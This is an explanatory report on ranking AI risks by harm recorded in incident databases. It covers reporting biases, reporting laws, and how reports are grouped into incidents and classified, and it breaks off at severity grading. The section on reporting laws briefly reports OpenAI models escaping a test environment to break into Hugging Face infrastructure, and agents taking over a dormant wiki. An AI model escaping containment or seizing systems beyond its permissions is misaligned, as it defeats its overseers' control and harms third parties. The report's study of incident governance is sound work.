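# Ranking AI Risks by the Harm Recorded in Incidents

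## The proposal and the terms it depends on

Ranking AI risks by recorded harm is a way to decide which ones to deal with first. Analysts gather reports of events in which AI systems hurt people, sort the events into types of failure such as fraud or false information, and rank the types by how often they occur and how bad the results are. Companies and regulators then start at the top of the list. Most published guidance on AI risk is instead meant to cover everything that could go wrong, and it leaves readers to work out what matters most.

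### A catalogue of more than 1,700 risks

The largest catalogue of this kind is the AI Risk Repository, a free online database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built with colleagues elsewhere. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reported that it held 777 risks from 43 earlier frameworks at its launch in August 2024. By the end of that year it held more than 1,000 risks from 56 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024). The initiative's current page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, gives more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks.

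*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) compiles AI risks from documents that classify them. The team searched academic databases for these documents, asked the people who wrote them what else to include, and checked both the works the documents cited and the works that cited them. They copied out every risk with a quotation and page number, keeping to the way the source presented it. They then chose the existing classification that best fitted the risks and sorted them into it, changing the categories and trying again when a risk did not fit.

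This process produced two classifications. The first covers causes: whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, whether on purpose or not, and whether before or after the system goes into use. The second covers subject matter, and it is the one that most current studies of AI incidents borrow. It has seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
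- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

Under these sit 24 subdomains (23 in the first version), such as "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation".

A catalogue like this covers more risks than a short list can. Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains and the fullest mentioned 19, so a company that worked from a single framework would probably have overlooked most of the field. The catalogue also provides a common vocabulary, since earlier authors had used words like "privacy" for different things. According to MIT Sloan, the university's business school, the repository gives auditors a shared understanding of the risks they have to check. An auditor can ask a developer what it has done about each subdomain and find gaps, including in risks that a list of the ten worst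 problems would omit.

The repository does not, however, rank its risks by importance. Its percentages measure how much framework authors have written about each subject. In the March 2025 version, which held 1,612 risks, 9% of the entries concerned systems that lack capability or robustness, 5% concerned fraud and manipulation, and 3% concerned false or misleading information. If thirty authors describe a danger, it can produce thirty entries, whether or not it has ever hurt anyone. Slattery and colleagues suggest that users who want priorities could add expert ratings to the taxonomy. Slattery also said, in VentureBeat's *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks*, that the next phase of research should show which risks worry experts most. A Delphi study, which surveys people in repeated rounds, has since collected judgements from 272 experts.

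### Deciding what comes first

Risk managers have long assumed that nobody can treat every risk at once. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies this to AI in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's opening chapter, says that trying to eliminate risk entirely can backfire, because some failures will happen anyway and unrealistic expectations waste scarce resources and make triage (sorting cases by urgency) impractical. NIST advises organisations to give their most urgent and thorough attention to the risks they judge highest in their own setting. As a rough starting point, it suggests that systems that handle personal data, or whose outputs affect people, may deserve an early look. It also says that where severe harm is already happening, or a catastrophe is possible, development and deployment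 should stop until the organisation can manage the risk.

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), a general standard known as ISO 31000, divides risk assessment into three steps. An organisation first identifies its risks. It then analyses them, which includes considering how likely each one is and how serious the consequences would be. Finally, it evaluates them by comparing the results with criteria it set beforehand to see where it needs to do more. A catalogue helps mainly with the first step. ISO advises that the plan that follows the assessment "should clearly identify the order" in which the organisation will treat its risks.

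Both bodies therefore tell organisations to set an order, and neither supplies one. The organisation has to find its own estimates of likelihood and harm, and NIST concedes that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk. Records of past incidents are one obvious place to look for such estimates. (Both texts are also due to change: NIST is revising its framework, and ISO has marked its standard for revision.)

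A well-known criticism of catalogues comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of an expert body that advised the United Nations Secretary-General. Its members called a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time "a fool's errand", because AI is everywhere and changes quickly. This gives advocates of ranking only limited support. The remark is about a list meant to last for all time, and the MIT group keeps adding to its database and does not present it as final. The advisers also wrote that risk management has to go beyond "listing or prioritizing risks". They wanted policymakers to ask who is at risk, where, and who should be accountable, none of which can be learned from a ranking of failure types. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) replied to the remark directly in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. They accepted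 that the work is hard but argued that a clear classification of harms is still necessary, partly because it lets ordinary people recognise and report what has happened to them.

### The three collections

Most rankings draw on one or more of three public collections.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) consists of incidents that human editors write up from public reports. Its founders modeled it on the CVE program, which catalogues software vulnerabilities. It held more than 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By September 2026, the numbering on its home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached 1697.

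The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and uses language models to pick out relevant events from a feed of world news. The OECD acknowledges in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that AIM probably captures only a subset of what happens.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. It held more than 1,500 incidents and issues in 2024, when Abercrombie and colleagues used it to design their classification.

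### The terms, in one invented case

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. A father asks how much fever medicine to give his young daughter. The chatbot gives a figure that is twice the correct dose, he follows the advice, and the girl spends two nights in hospital.

The **harm** is what happened to the girl. Abercrombie and colleagues define harm as any damage, including physical and mental damage, that other people suffer because someone used an AI, algorithmic or automated system. They allow one event to involve several harms, so the father's distress could count too. Other harms in the databases include lost money, ruined reputations and violations of civil rights.

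In this field, an **incident** is the whole event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused or contributed to harm. The allegation is enough for an entry in the AI Incident Database, which records what public sources report and does not rule on every factual claim, according to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). Its editors do test for causation by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Without the chatbot, the father would presumably have read the label, so the case qualifies, even though he and the pharmacy chain may share the blame.

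A **hazard** is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. The same chatbot was a hazard a week earlier, when it would have given the wrong dose to anyone who asked but nobody had acted on its answer.

The databases differ in how they treat a case that falls between the two. Suppose the father has already measured out the medicine when a visiting nurse stops him. Atherton and McGregor class this as near harm, because someone outside the system prevented the injury, and they count near harm as an incident. They would usually not count it if the chatbot's own safety filter had blocked the answer. The OECD reserves "incident" for actual harm, so it would class the same event as only a hazard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025, and its own working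 definition includes near misses. Two databases could therefore record the same events and publish different incident totals.

NIST defines **risk** as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. ISO's broader definition, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", includes good surprises as well as bad ones; the NIST sense is the useful one here. For the pharmacy chain, the risk combines the chance that a wrong dose will injure someone in the coming year with the likely severity of the injury. An incident is a past event, or an alleged one, so anyone who ranks risks by incidents has to estimate future harm from records of the past.

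**Severity** is how bad the harm from a single incident was. Analysts usually grade it from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A short hospital stay with a full recovery might get a 3, and a death would get a higher grade. Severity doesn't measure how often such incidents happen.

**Exposure** is the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred. Suppose the chain's chatbot has led to three overdoses and a competitor's chatbot has led to one. If customers asked the chain's chatbot three million questions about doses and asked the competitor's only 100,000, the chain's led to one overdose per million questions and the competitor's led to ten. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure.

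Someone also has to assign the overdose to a **failure type**, one of the categories being ranked, before it can affect a ranking. The most obvious fit in the MIT scheme is "False or misleading information". A coder could also justify "Overreliance and unsafe use", whose definition mentions inappropriate use of AI in a medical emergency, and the incident would then count toward that category instead.

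### The argument and its three premises

Abercrombie and colleagues come near to the proposal when they write that databases such as AIAAIC and AIM can help policymakers set priorities for regulation and enforcement. They also hold that a model for managing risk should combine the likelihood of an incident with its expected harm. The full case for acting on a ranking needs more than this. It rests on three premises:

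1. The records reflect real harm well enough to put failure types in the right order.
2. Past harm is a good guide to coming harm.
3. People who build and deploy AI act more on a short ranked list than on a comprehensive framework.

If all three hold, a short list of failure types, ranked by recorded harm, should prevent more harm than another attempt at a complete catalogue. Most rankings still need a catalogue, at least to supply the categories.

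The first premise requires the databases to put harms in the right order, but not to have the right totals. Suppose that in one year chatbots cause 1,000 medication injuries and hiring software causes 10,000 unfair rejections. If one event in 100 of each type reaches a database, the records show 10 injuries and 100 rejections, and ranking by number of events gives the correct order. If one injury in 20 is recorded but only one rejection in 1,000, the records show 50 injuries and 10 rejections, and the order is reversed. The premise can therefore hold despite heavy under-reporting if all types of harm are under-reported at similar rates, but journalists find some kinds of harm much easier to report than others.

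Even perfect records would not establish the second premise. The pharmacy chain could replace the model behind its chatbot next month and keep the chatbot's name. Atherton and McGregor caution that a system in 2026 may differ technically from the one that had the same name in 2022. New uses of AI may also cause kinds of failure that have not occurred before. ISO recommends that organisations consider future expectations as well as historical and current information.

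The third premise is that a short ranking will influence what readers do more than a comprehensive document will. Security engineers have a familiar precedent in the OWASP Top 10, a short list of risks to web applications, but a list can be famous without changing what people do. A developer might read the ranking with interest and still spend the year on a comprehensive standard because its customers or regulators demand it.

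Any one of the three premises can fail while the other two hold, with different consequences. If only the third fails, the ranking still accurately shows where harm is likely to occur, but its publishers gain nothing by keeping it short. If the first or second fails and the third holds, people will follow a wrong list, and the more closely they follow it, the more effort they will divert from the failures that do the most damage.

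## Which harmful events reach the databases

Public databases record only a fraction of the harm that AI causes. An event can enter one only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with AI, and describes it somewhere that an editor or a news-scanning program will look. Some types of failure meet these conditions much more easily than others, which is the main reason to doubt that the records rank them correctly.

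Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route into a database as a funnel with six filters:

1. Detection: the harm happens and people are able to notice it.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. Recording: someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
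5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the event fits the database's definition of an incident.

In their first example, an American chatbot gives a shocking answer, the answer goes viral, and the company issues a public statement. That event will very probably end up in a database. In their second, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country gives lower scores to everyone who lives in certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue it, and no journalist writes about it. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody ever names the pattern. That event will probably leave no record, although it may well have hurt more people.

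### From the harm to a record

Car crashes and offensive chatbot output are easier to detect than discrimination or privacy loss. A person who receives an offensive answer from a chatbot can see at once what is wrong with it. An applicant whom a credit model turns down sees only a rejection, and would need to compare hundreds of other applications to discover that her postcode was the reason. Privacy loss is hard to detect because people often don't know who holds their data.

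The databases also miss harmful events in private conversations. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in 2025 chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 4 million conversations with users in the United States. Their search of the AI Incident Database (AIID) for the same year found six cases involving individual people, too few to reveal the scale of the problem. The two figures measure different things, because most bad replies do not lead to an injury. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI's published rates hold for other companies' chatbots.

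AI's role is harder to establish in a crime than in an incident involving a chatbot. A woman who sends money to a caller with her son's voice may never learn that the caller used AI to copy it. Criminals do not disclose their methods, and their failed attempts mostly go unreported, so the databases miss much of the fraud and hacking that involves AI. They can also include attacks that may not have involved AI. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 289 cyberattacks since 2023 in which someone has stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. The tracker grades 146 of these as confirmed. In another 110, a security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code, and in the remaining 33 the evidence is thin.

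One screenshot is enough to record the chatbot's answer. A fatal crash generates police files and sometimes an official investigation, which is one reason transport is so well documented. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied all 962 incidents in the AIID as of March 2025 and found that most had no official investigation. For the credit model, the only evidence may be the lender's own files, which the lender has no particular reason to keep after switching to a new system.

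### From the record to the database

Whoever holds the record still has to disclose it. The lender can stay silent, but the chatbot company has little choice because the public has already seen the answer. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, point out that reporting to the AIID and the AIAAIC repository is voluntary and brings no reward. Employees who know about a failure also have reasons to keep quiet. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, who reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries for *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, identify fear of exposure and reprisal as a primary reason individuals do not report, and this fear persists even when the system is anonymous. Governments sometimes suppress information about incidents linked to terrorism.

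Customers complain mostly to the company. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a public authority. If AI users behave similarly, the firm that runs a chatbot has the best collection of complaints about it. The AIID has tried since 2023 to get companies to respond publicly to incidents, with little success. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the reports its editors had tagged as responses did not meet the database's own definition of a response.

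Which events reach the databases depends heavily on the news. The OECD's monitor (AIM) works from a news feed, and most submissions to the AIID are news articles. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, so coverage favours new kinds of failure and famous victims over routine cases. For example, the first deepfake of a head of state gets more coverage than another romance scam. Richards and colleagues believe that only a very small fraction of the events that do make the news reach the AIID.

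Finally, the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident, and the three collections' definitions differ on more than near misses. AIAAIC also accepts controversies. Agarwal and Nene found that it listed a complaint about Adobe training an image generator on competitors' images, which might not count as an incident in other databases. AIID editors look for discrete events, so slow and diffuse harms are less likely to be included. The credit model's harm could be left out for this reason even if it passed the other five filters, because no single rejection would stand out as the incident.

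### How small biases add up

Mengesha and colleagues note that these biases multiply. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of passing each filter, given that it passed the one before. Its chance of passing all six is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If the chance at each filter is 70%, the overall chance falls to 0.7⁶, or 12%. A type of failure that is only somewhat harder to notice, attribute and report at each stage is therefore less than a quarter as likely to appear in the database. A single filter that few events pass has an even stronger effect. An event with a 95% chance at five filters and a 1% chance at the sixth has less than a 1% chance overall.

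Unequal recording rates can reverse a ranking, as with the medication injuries and unfair rejections earlier. If a database records 20% of 1,000 events of one type and 1% of 10,000 events of another, the rarer type has 200 entries and the more common type has 100. This can happen without an extreme bias at any one filter, since an overall rate of 20% means passing each filter about 76% of the time, and a rate of 1% means passing each about 46% of the time.

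These percentages are invented, and estimating the true ones is a separate statistical problem. Aviation shows how complete records can be when an industry sets out to collect them. According to one study that Wei and Heim cite, the US Federal Aviation Administration's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of those reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total.

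### Who supplies the reports

Anyone can submit an incident to the AIID, but most submissions come from a small group. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, an average of 40 each. The other 934 were anonymous. Most contributors had come across an article and sent it in, though some ran keyword alerts or used translation software to look for cases in other languages.

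Submissions were even more concentrated earlier on. Agarwal and Nene found that by May 2024 four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AIID, and one of them had submitted 149 out of 657. According to Richards and colleagues, the most active submitters are current or former editors of the database. Without these editors there would be much less to study, but their interests and free time affect the statistics. For instance, seven AIID incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suspect that this number may reflect what a small team of editors chose to submit.

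The same problem affects the number of press reports attached to each incident, which might otherwise serve as a measure of importance. In the data that Richards and colleagues studied, this number ranged from 1 to 58. The database's designers had expected it to indicate how much interest an incident had attracted, because they assumed that many different people would send in reports, but often a single prolific submitter sends in most of them. One such submitter told the researchers that they stopped searching when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when they ran out of time. An incident with 30 reports may therefore have had a more diligent submitter than an incident with three. Richards and colleagues decided not to treat the number as a key factor in their analysis, and a ranking of AI risks should probably not use it as a weight.

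Language and geography skew the records further. Almost all the media reports in the AIID are in English. The outlets that Agarwal and Nene found most often were British and American, led by the *Guardian* with 143 reports, *The Verge* with 95 and the *New York Times* with 94. AIAAIC records countries, and 424 of its 905 incidents (46.9%) concerned the United States alone. The United Kingdom had 59, China 53 and India 21. Some of this gap is presumably real, as American companies build and use a great deal of AI, but the United States is unlikely to have twenty times as many harmful events as India, which has about four times as many people. A ranking based on these records mostly reflects the failures that English-speaking journalists notice, and types of harm that are common elsewhere may rank too low.

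### Why the counts keep rising

The AIID grew from 657 incidents in May 2024 to 1,460 when Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026. They try to separate three possible causes of such an increase: people report a larger share of events, people use AI more, or each use of AI has become more dangerous. If AI caused 1,000 harmful events every year and the share that reached a database rose from 5% to 15%, the change in reporting alone would triple the yearly count from 50 to 150.

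Their study of chatbots and self-harm illustrates the first cause. They searched AIM for relevant incidents in the United States and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Many of the matches were duplicates or general articles about the problem. Removing these left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Most of the increase came from journalists writing far more about the subject, partly because families had sued.

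Press attention rises faster for some types of failure than for others, so it can change their ranking as well as the total number of recorded incidents. AI Hacking Incidents lists 80 attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to mid-November, but cautions that these figures count only attacks that people noticed and wrote up. For 201 of its 289 attacks, it found only one independent publisher. If that firm or newspaper had not published, the attack would probably be missing from the tracker.

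### What companies know

Developers can see much of what the public record lacks. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that in a given week, around 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users at the end of that year, so the rate implies over a million people a week. News articles could not have produced that figure. By May 2026 Google had not released a comparable one for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot.

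Companies also know about misbehaviour that has not hurt anyone. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios story from September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had acted in problematic ways, most with no known real-world harm. Such events would add little to a ranking of past harm, but safety researchers in other industries value them because they provide many more cases to learn from than major accidents do. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

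### Mandatory reporting

Governments have started to require companies to report some incidents. The main laws apply to different companies and start at different times:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
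| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| California, SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches, loss of control | State authorities | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as in California | State authorities | January 2027 |

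The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the date Article 73 would take effect. In May 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, on which Article 73's reporting duty depends, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. Article 55 kept its original date, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models.

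Illinois has joined California and New York in setting its own rules, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Since 2023, China has required generative AI providers to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems.

None of the laws in the table requires anyone to publish the reports. In the EU, the reports go to separate authorities that have no duty to combine them. Even if every company complied fully, the AIID, AIM and AIAAIC would gain nothing unless an authority chose to release the reports or a journalist found out.

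The definitions also leave a lot out. Under the AI Act, as DLA Piper (2025) sets out, an incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Several of these terms are vague. Mengesha and colleagues add that the definition excludes many harms that most people would call serious.

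In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but after the hack it asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the hack was reportable under European law but that future incidents may not be.

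Companies sometimes report more than they have to. OpenAI also filed a serious incident report with the European Commission after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the episode does not clearly meet the legal definition, and notes that the Commission has not said which article the company filed under. The Commission still lacks a full count of incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many occurred and where they affected the EU.

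### Which biases the laws would remove

Reporting duties mainly affect the middle steps between a harmful event and its entry in a database. Providers covered by Article 55 must track and document serious incidents, which should produce lasting records, and they can no longer decide freely whether to disclose the incidents. Reporting doesn't depend on a journalist's interest, and an incident in Estonia should reach the authorities as readily as one in Ireland.

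Experience outside AI suggests that what companies report depends heavily on how precisely the law defines what they must report. Wei and Heim describe American state laws that required companies to notify the authorities of data breaches but made an exception for encrypted data. Some companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Carmakers have also exploited vague wording by telling safety investigators that a defect was not safety-related. In one case, the carmaker later recalled the cars for that same defect.

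Wei and Heim also warn that one system can rarely both punish companies and help them learn, because people who expect a fine are less willing to volunteer information. American aviation separates the two functions. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects confidential reports from aviation workers, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use them for enforcement. The scheme has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. A railway scheme modelled on it attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, so AI developers may well not join a voluntary system. Without one, the laws would still leave out most near misses and lesser harms, although the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks its signatories to consider near misses.

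Detecting and attributing harm would remain difficult even with a legal duty to report it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that denies people loans among the high-risk uses, and A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of what financial firms would have to report. So from December 2027, the provider of the postcode model would have to report the discrimination if the model were used in the EU. But the provider would first have to discover the pattern and accept that it broke the law. Tech Policy Press's *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises the draft guidance for assuming single failures with simple causes. The article is mainly about AI systems that interact, but the assumption also fits thousands of slightly unfair credit decisions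 badly. If the lender operated outside the EU, the reporting duty would not apply.

Mandatory reporting can also introduce a new bias. In the main American database for problems with medical products, manufacturers submit about 90% of the reports because the law requires them to. If regulators published the AI reports they received, failures of frontier models and high-risk systems would become much more visible, while criminals who use AI for fraud would still not report it. Frontier-model failures could then overtake fraud in a ranking even if they caused no more harm than before.

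## How reports become counted and graded incidents

Before news articles about AI harm can be used to rank risks, an editor or a language model must decide which articles describe the same incident, what type of failure it was, and how severe the harm was. Careful people make these decisions differently, and the differences can change the ranking.

### Grouping reports into incidents

Suppose a newspaper reports the overdose linked to the pharmacy chatbot in March, the girl's parents sue the chain in May, and a regulator opens an investigation in November. Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) would record one incident and attach all the coverage to it. Atherton and McGregor treat a report as evidence and an incident as the editors' summary of an event. A lawsuit or an apology that follows from an earlier event does not count as a new incident.

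At first the AIID accepted only incidents, and its editors built up a backlog of reports that described a danger but no specific harm. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed a second category, the **issue**, which is close to what the OECD calls a hazard. Their example was facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The database had received at least nine reports about it, but the editors were waiting for a known misidentification before they created an incident. The editors could instead have counted those reports by deciding that the system's existence already harmed Palestinians' privacy.

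McGregor and colleagues also introduced the **variant**, a further event that involves the same system, the same causes and similar harm. If the checkpoint system misidentified 500 people, editors could file one incident with 499 variants, because writing 500 full entries would overwhelm them. Those 500 misidentifications would then count as one incident. A ranking based on incident counts therefore understates failures of a single popular product. For example, fifty overdoses from one company's chatbot could count as one incident, while five overdoses from five companies' chatbots would count as five.

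Editors do not always apply the rule. Atherton and McGregor let them create separate incidents when treating an event as a variant would hide differences in place, people or official response. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, many crashes involving the same car models have their own entries, yet a single entry covers a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal also has one entry. A discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of tax fraud, many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. Editors could have made each family an incident, but nobody can say exactly when the harm started or ended.

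Some harms can also count twice. Atherton and McGregor allow one entry for a whole disinformation campaign and another for a single deepfake within it, if both are useful to people who search the database.

The OECD's monitor (AIM) groups reports automatically. It takes its data from a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event. Language models label each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. They then label the individual articles, and AIM gives the event the most common label, so an event with two "hazard" articles and one "incident" article counts as a hazard. Finally, a model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in AIM and decides whether to merge them.

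AIM adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to end up as separate events, so the pharmacy lawsuit in May and the investigation in November could each become a new incident. Such duplicates are one reason AIM held 9,218 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, while the AIID held 1,460. AIM also draws on far more news, but duplicates can explain much of the gap for some subjects, as with the 77 matches for chatbots and self-harm. Duplicates distort a ranking mainly when some types of failure have proportionally more of them than others. Failures that lead to lawsuits and long investigations probably have the most, because journalists keep returning to them.

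### When one entry stands for thousands of harms

Mengesha and colleagues' search of the AIID on the same subject had the opposite problem. They used a language model to find matching entries and estimate how many harms each described. The search found 12 entries for 2025. Six were the individual cases mentioned earlier. Three described safety tests in which researchers got harmful replies from chatbots. The other three were composite reports: a warning from the American Psychological Association about Character.AI, a statement by OpenAI on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and a study of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

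The growth from 2024 to 2025 depends almost entirely on what one counts:

| Unit | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people's cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Database entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms, as the model assessed them | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | roughly 5,000 to 55,000 times |

The OpenAI statement and the study of chatbot characters account for nearly all of the last figure. Each has the same weight as one person's suicide when entries are counted, but when harms are counted, these two documents, as interpreted by one model, outweigh everything else in the category. OpenAI's figure is also a doubtful fit for the category, because it describes users' state of mind rather than anything ChatGPT did to them.

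Under the AIID's current guide, from October 2026, editors would probably classify some of these reports as issues. Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to classify a study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifiable events, and usually to exclude failures that stay inside a test. But the guide applies mainly to new entries, and Atherton and McGregor want any clean-up of old ones to be a planned project. Until someone does that work, entries from different years will follow different rules.

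*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists the choice of unit for counting incidents as an unsolved problem, including whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes to many people. Counting victims instead is difficult because public reports often omit how many there were.

### Assigning a failure type

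Classifications designed to answer different questions categorize the overdose differently. The MIT taxonomy sorts by subject and would most likely put it under "False or misleading information".

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, described in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022), sorts incidents by technical cause. Annotators record what the system was for, how its developers built it, and what went wrong technically. The goal is usually clear from news reports, but annotators often have to infer the methods and failures from similar incidents and their own expertise, so they mark each label as "known" or "potential". For the overdose, they might suggest "distributional bias" if they suspected that the chatbot had learned mostly from text about adult doses.

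CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, sorts incidents by how the AI system led to the harm. It identified six mechanisms from reports in the AIID, including failures of human oversight and harms from the way an organisation integrates AI into its work. Either of these might fit the pharmacy chain's case, because the chain had let a chatbot answer questions about doses without a pharmacist checking the answers.

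Each answer suggests a different remedy: the first more accurate information, the second better training data and the third a pharmacist. CSET warns that measures aimed only at the model could neglect the two mechanisms just mentioned. Sidhu and colleagues see no harm in a database that uses several taxonomies, because each helps answer a different question. A short ranked list is less flexible, since its publisher has to choose one set of categories to rank.

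Ranking by technical cause would be especially awkward. In the first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor labelled, 51% of the labels were only "potential", and the average incident had 3.78 failure causes. If each cause counted in full, the average incident would add almost four events to the ranking. The taxonomy also fits misuse poorly. When a criminal clones a voice to defraud someone, the software may work as its developers intended, so there is no technical failure to record and the fraud would be left out of the ranking.

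The MIT taxonomy is also more practical to use because more incidents have been classified with it. By 2024, people had applied the GMF taxonomy to only 188 of the AIID's more than 750 incidents. A language model had sorted 1,498 incidents into the MIT domains by June 2026, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026).

### How the categories change the order

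The ranking of those 1,498 incidents depends heavily on the category boundaries. The largest domain was malicious actors, with 567 incidents. The MIT taxonomy divides it into three subdomains: disinformation and influence, cyberattacks and weapons, and fraud and scams. Purely for illustration, the table below assumes that each had a third of the 567 incidents, or 189. The second column ranks these subdomains separately. The third also merges disinformation with misinformation, on the view that false content is one problem whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

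| Place | Original domains | Malicious actors split | Disinformation merged with misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malicious actors (567) | System failures (314) | False content (385) |
| 2 | System failures (314) | Discrimination and toxicity (243) | System failures (314) |
| 3 | Discrimination and toxicity (243) | Misinformation (196) | Discrimination and toxicity (243) |
| 4 | Misinformation (196) | Disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud (189 each) | Cyberattacks and fraud (189 each) |

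Misuse drops from first place to joint fourth, and false content rises from fourth to first, although the incidents are the same. Each version is defensible. A publisher could often move a particular problem to the top of the list by defining its category broadly, whether deliberately or by accident.

Many incidents could fit more than one category, as the overdose could, but the MIT pipeline has to pick a single domain for each. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three language models independently sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 categories or "out of scope" and voted on the result. This more cautious approach flags incidents on which the models could not agree and shows which pairs of categories they confused. The analysis treats its counts for social harms such as discrimination as less reliable than those for security flaws, because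 only 342 of the incidents came from AIAAIC, the source of its social harms, and these read like news stories.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI methods that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Updating the taxonomy would make its categories useful again but would break comparisons with earlier years.

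### Grading severity

Most severity grades for AI incidents come from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify the AIID's entries. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes the original version, which called Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each incident:

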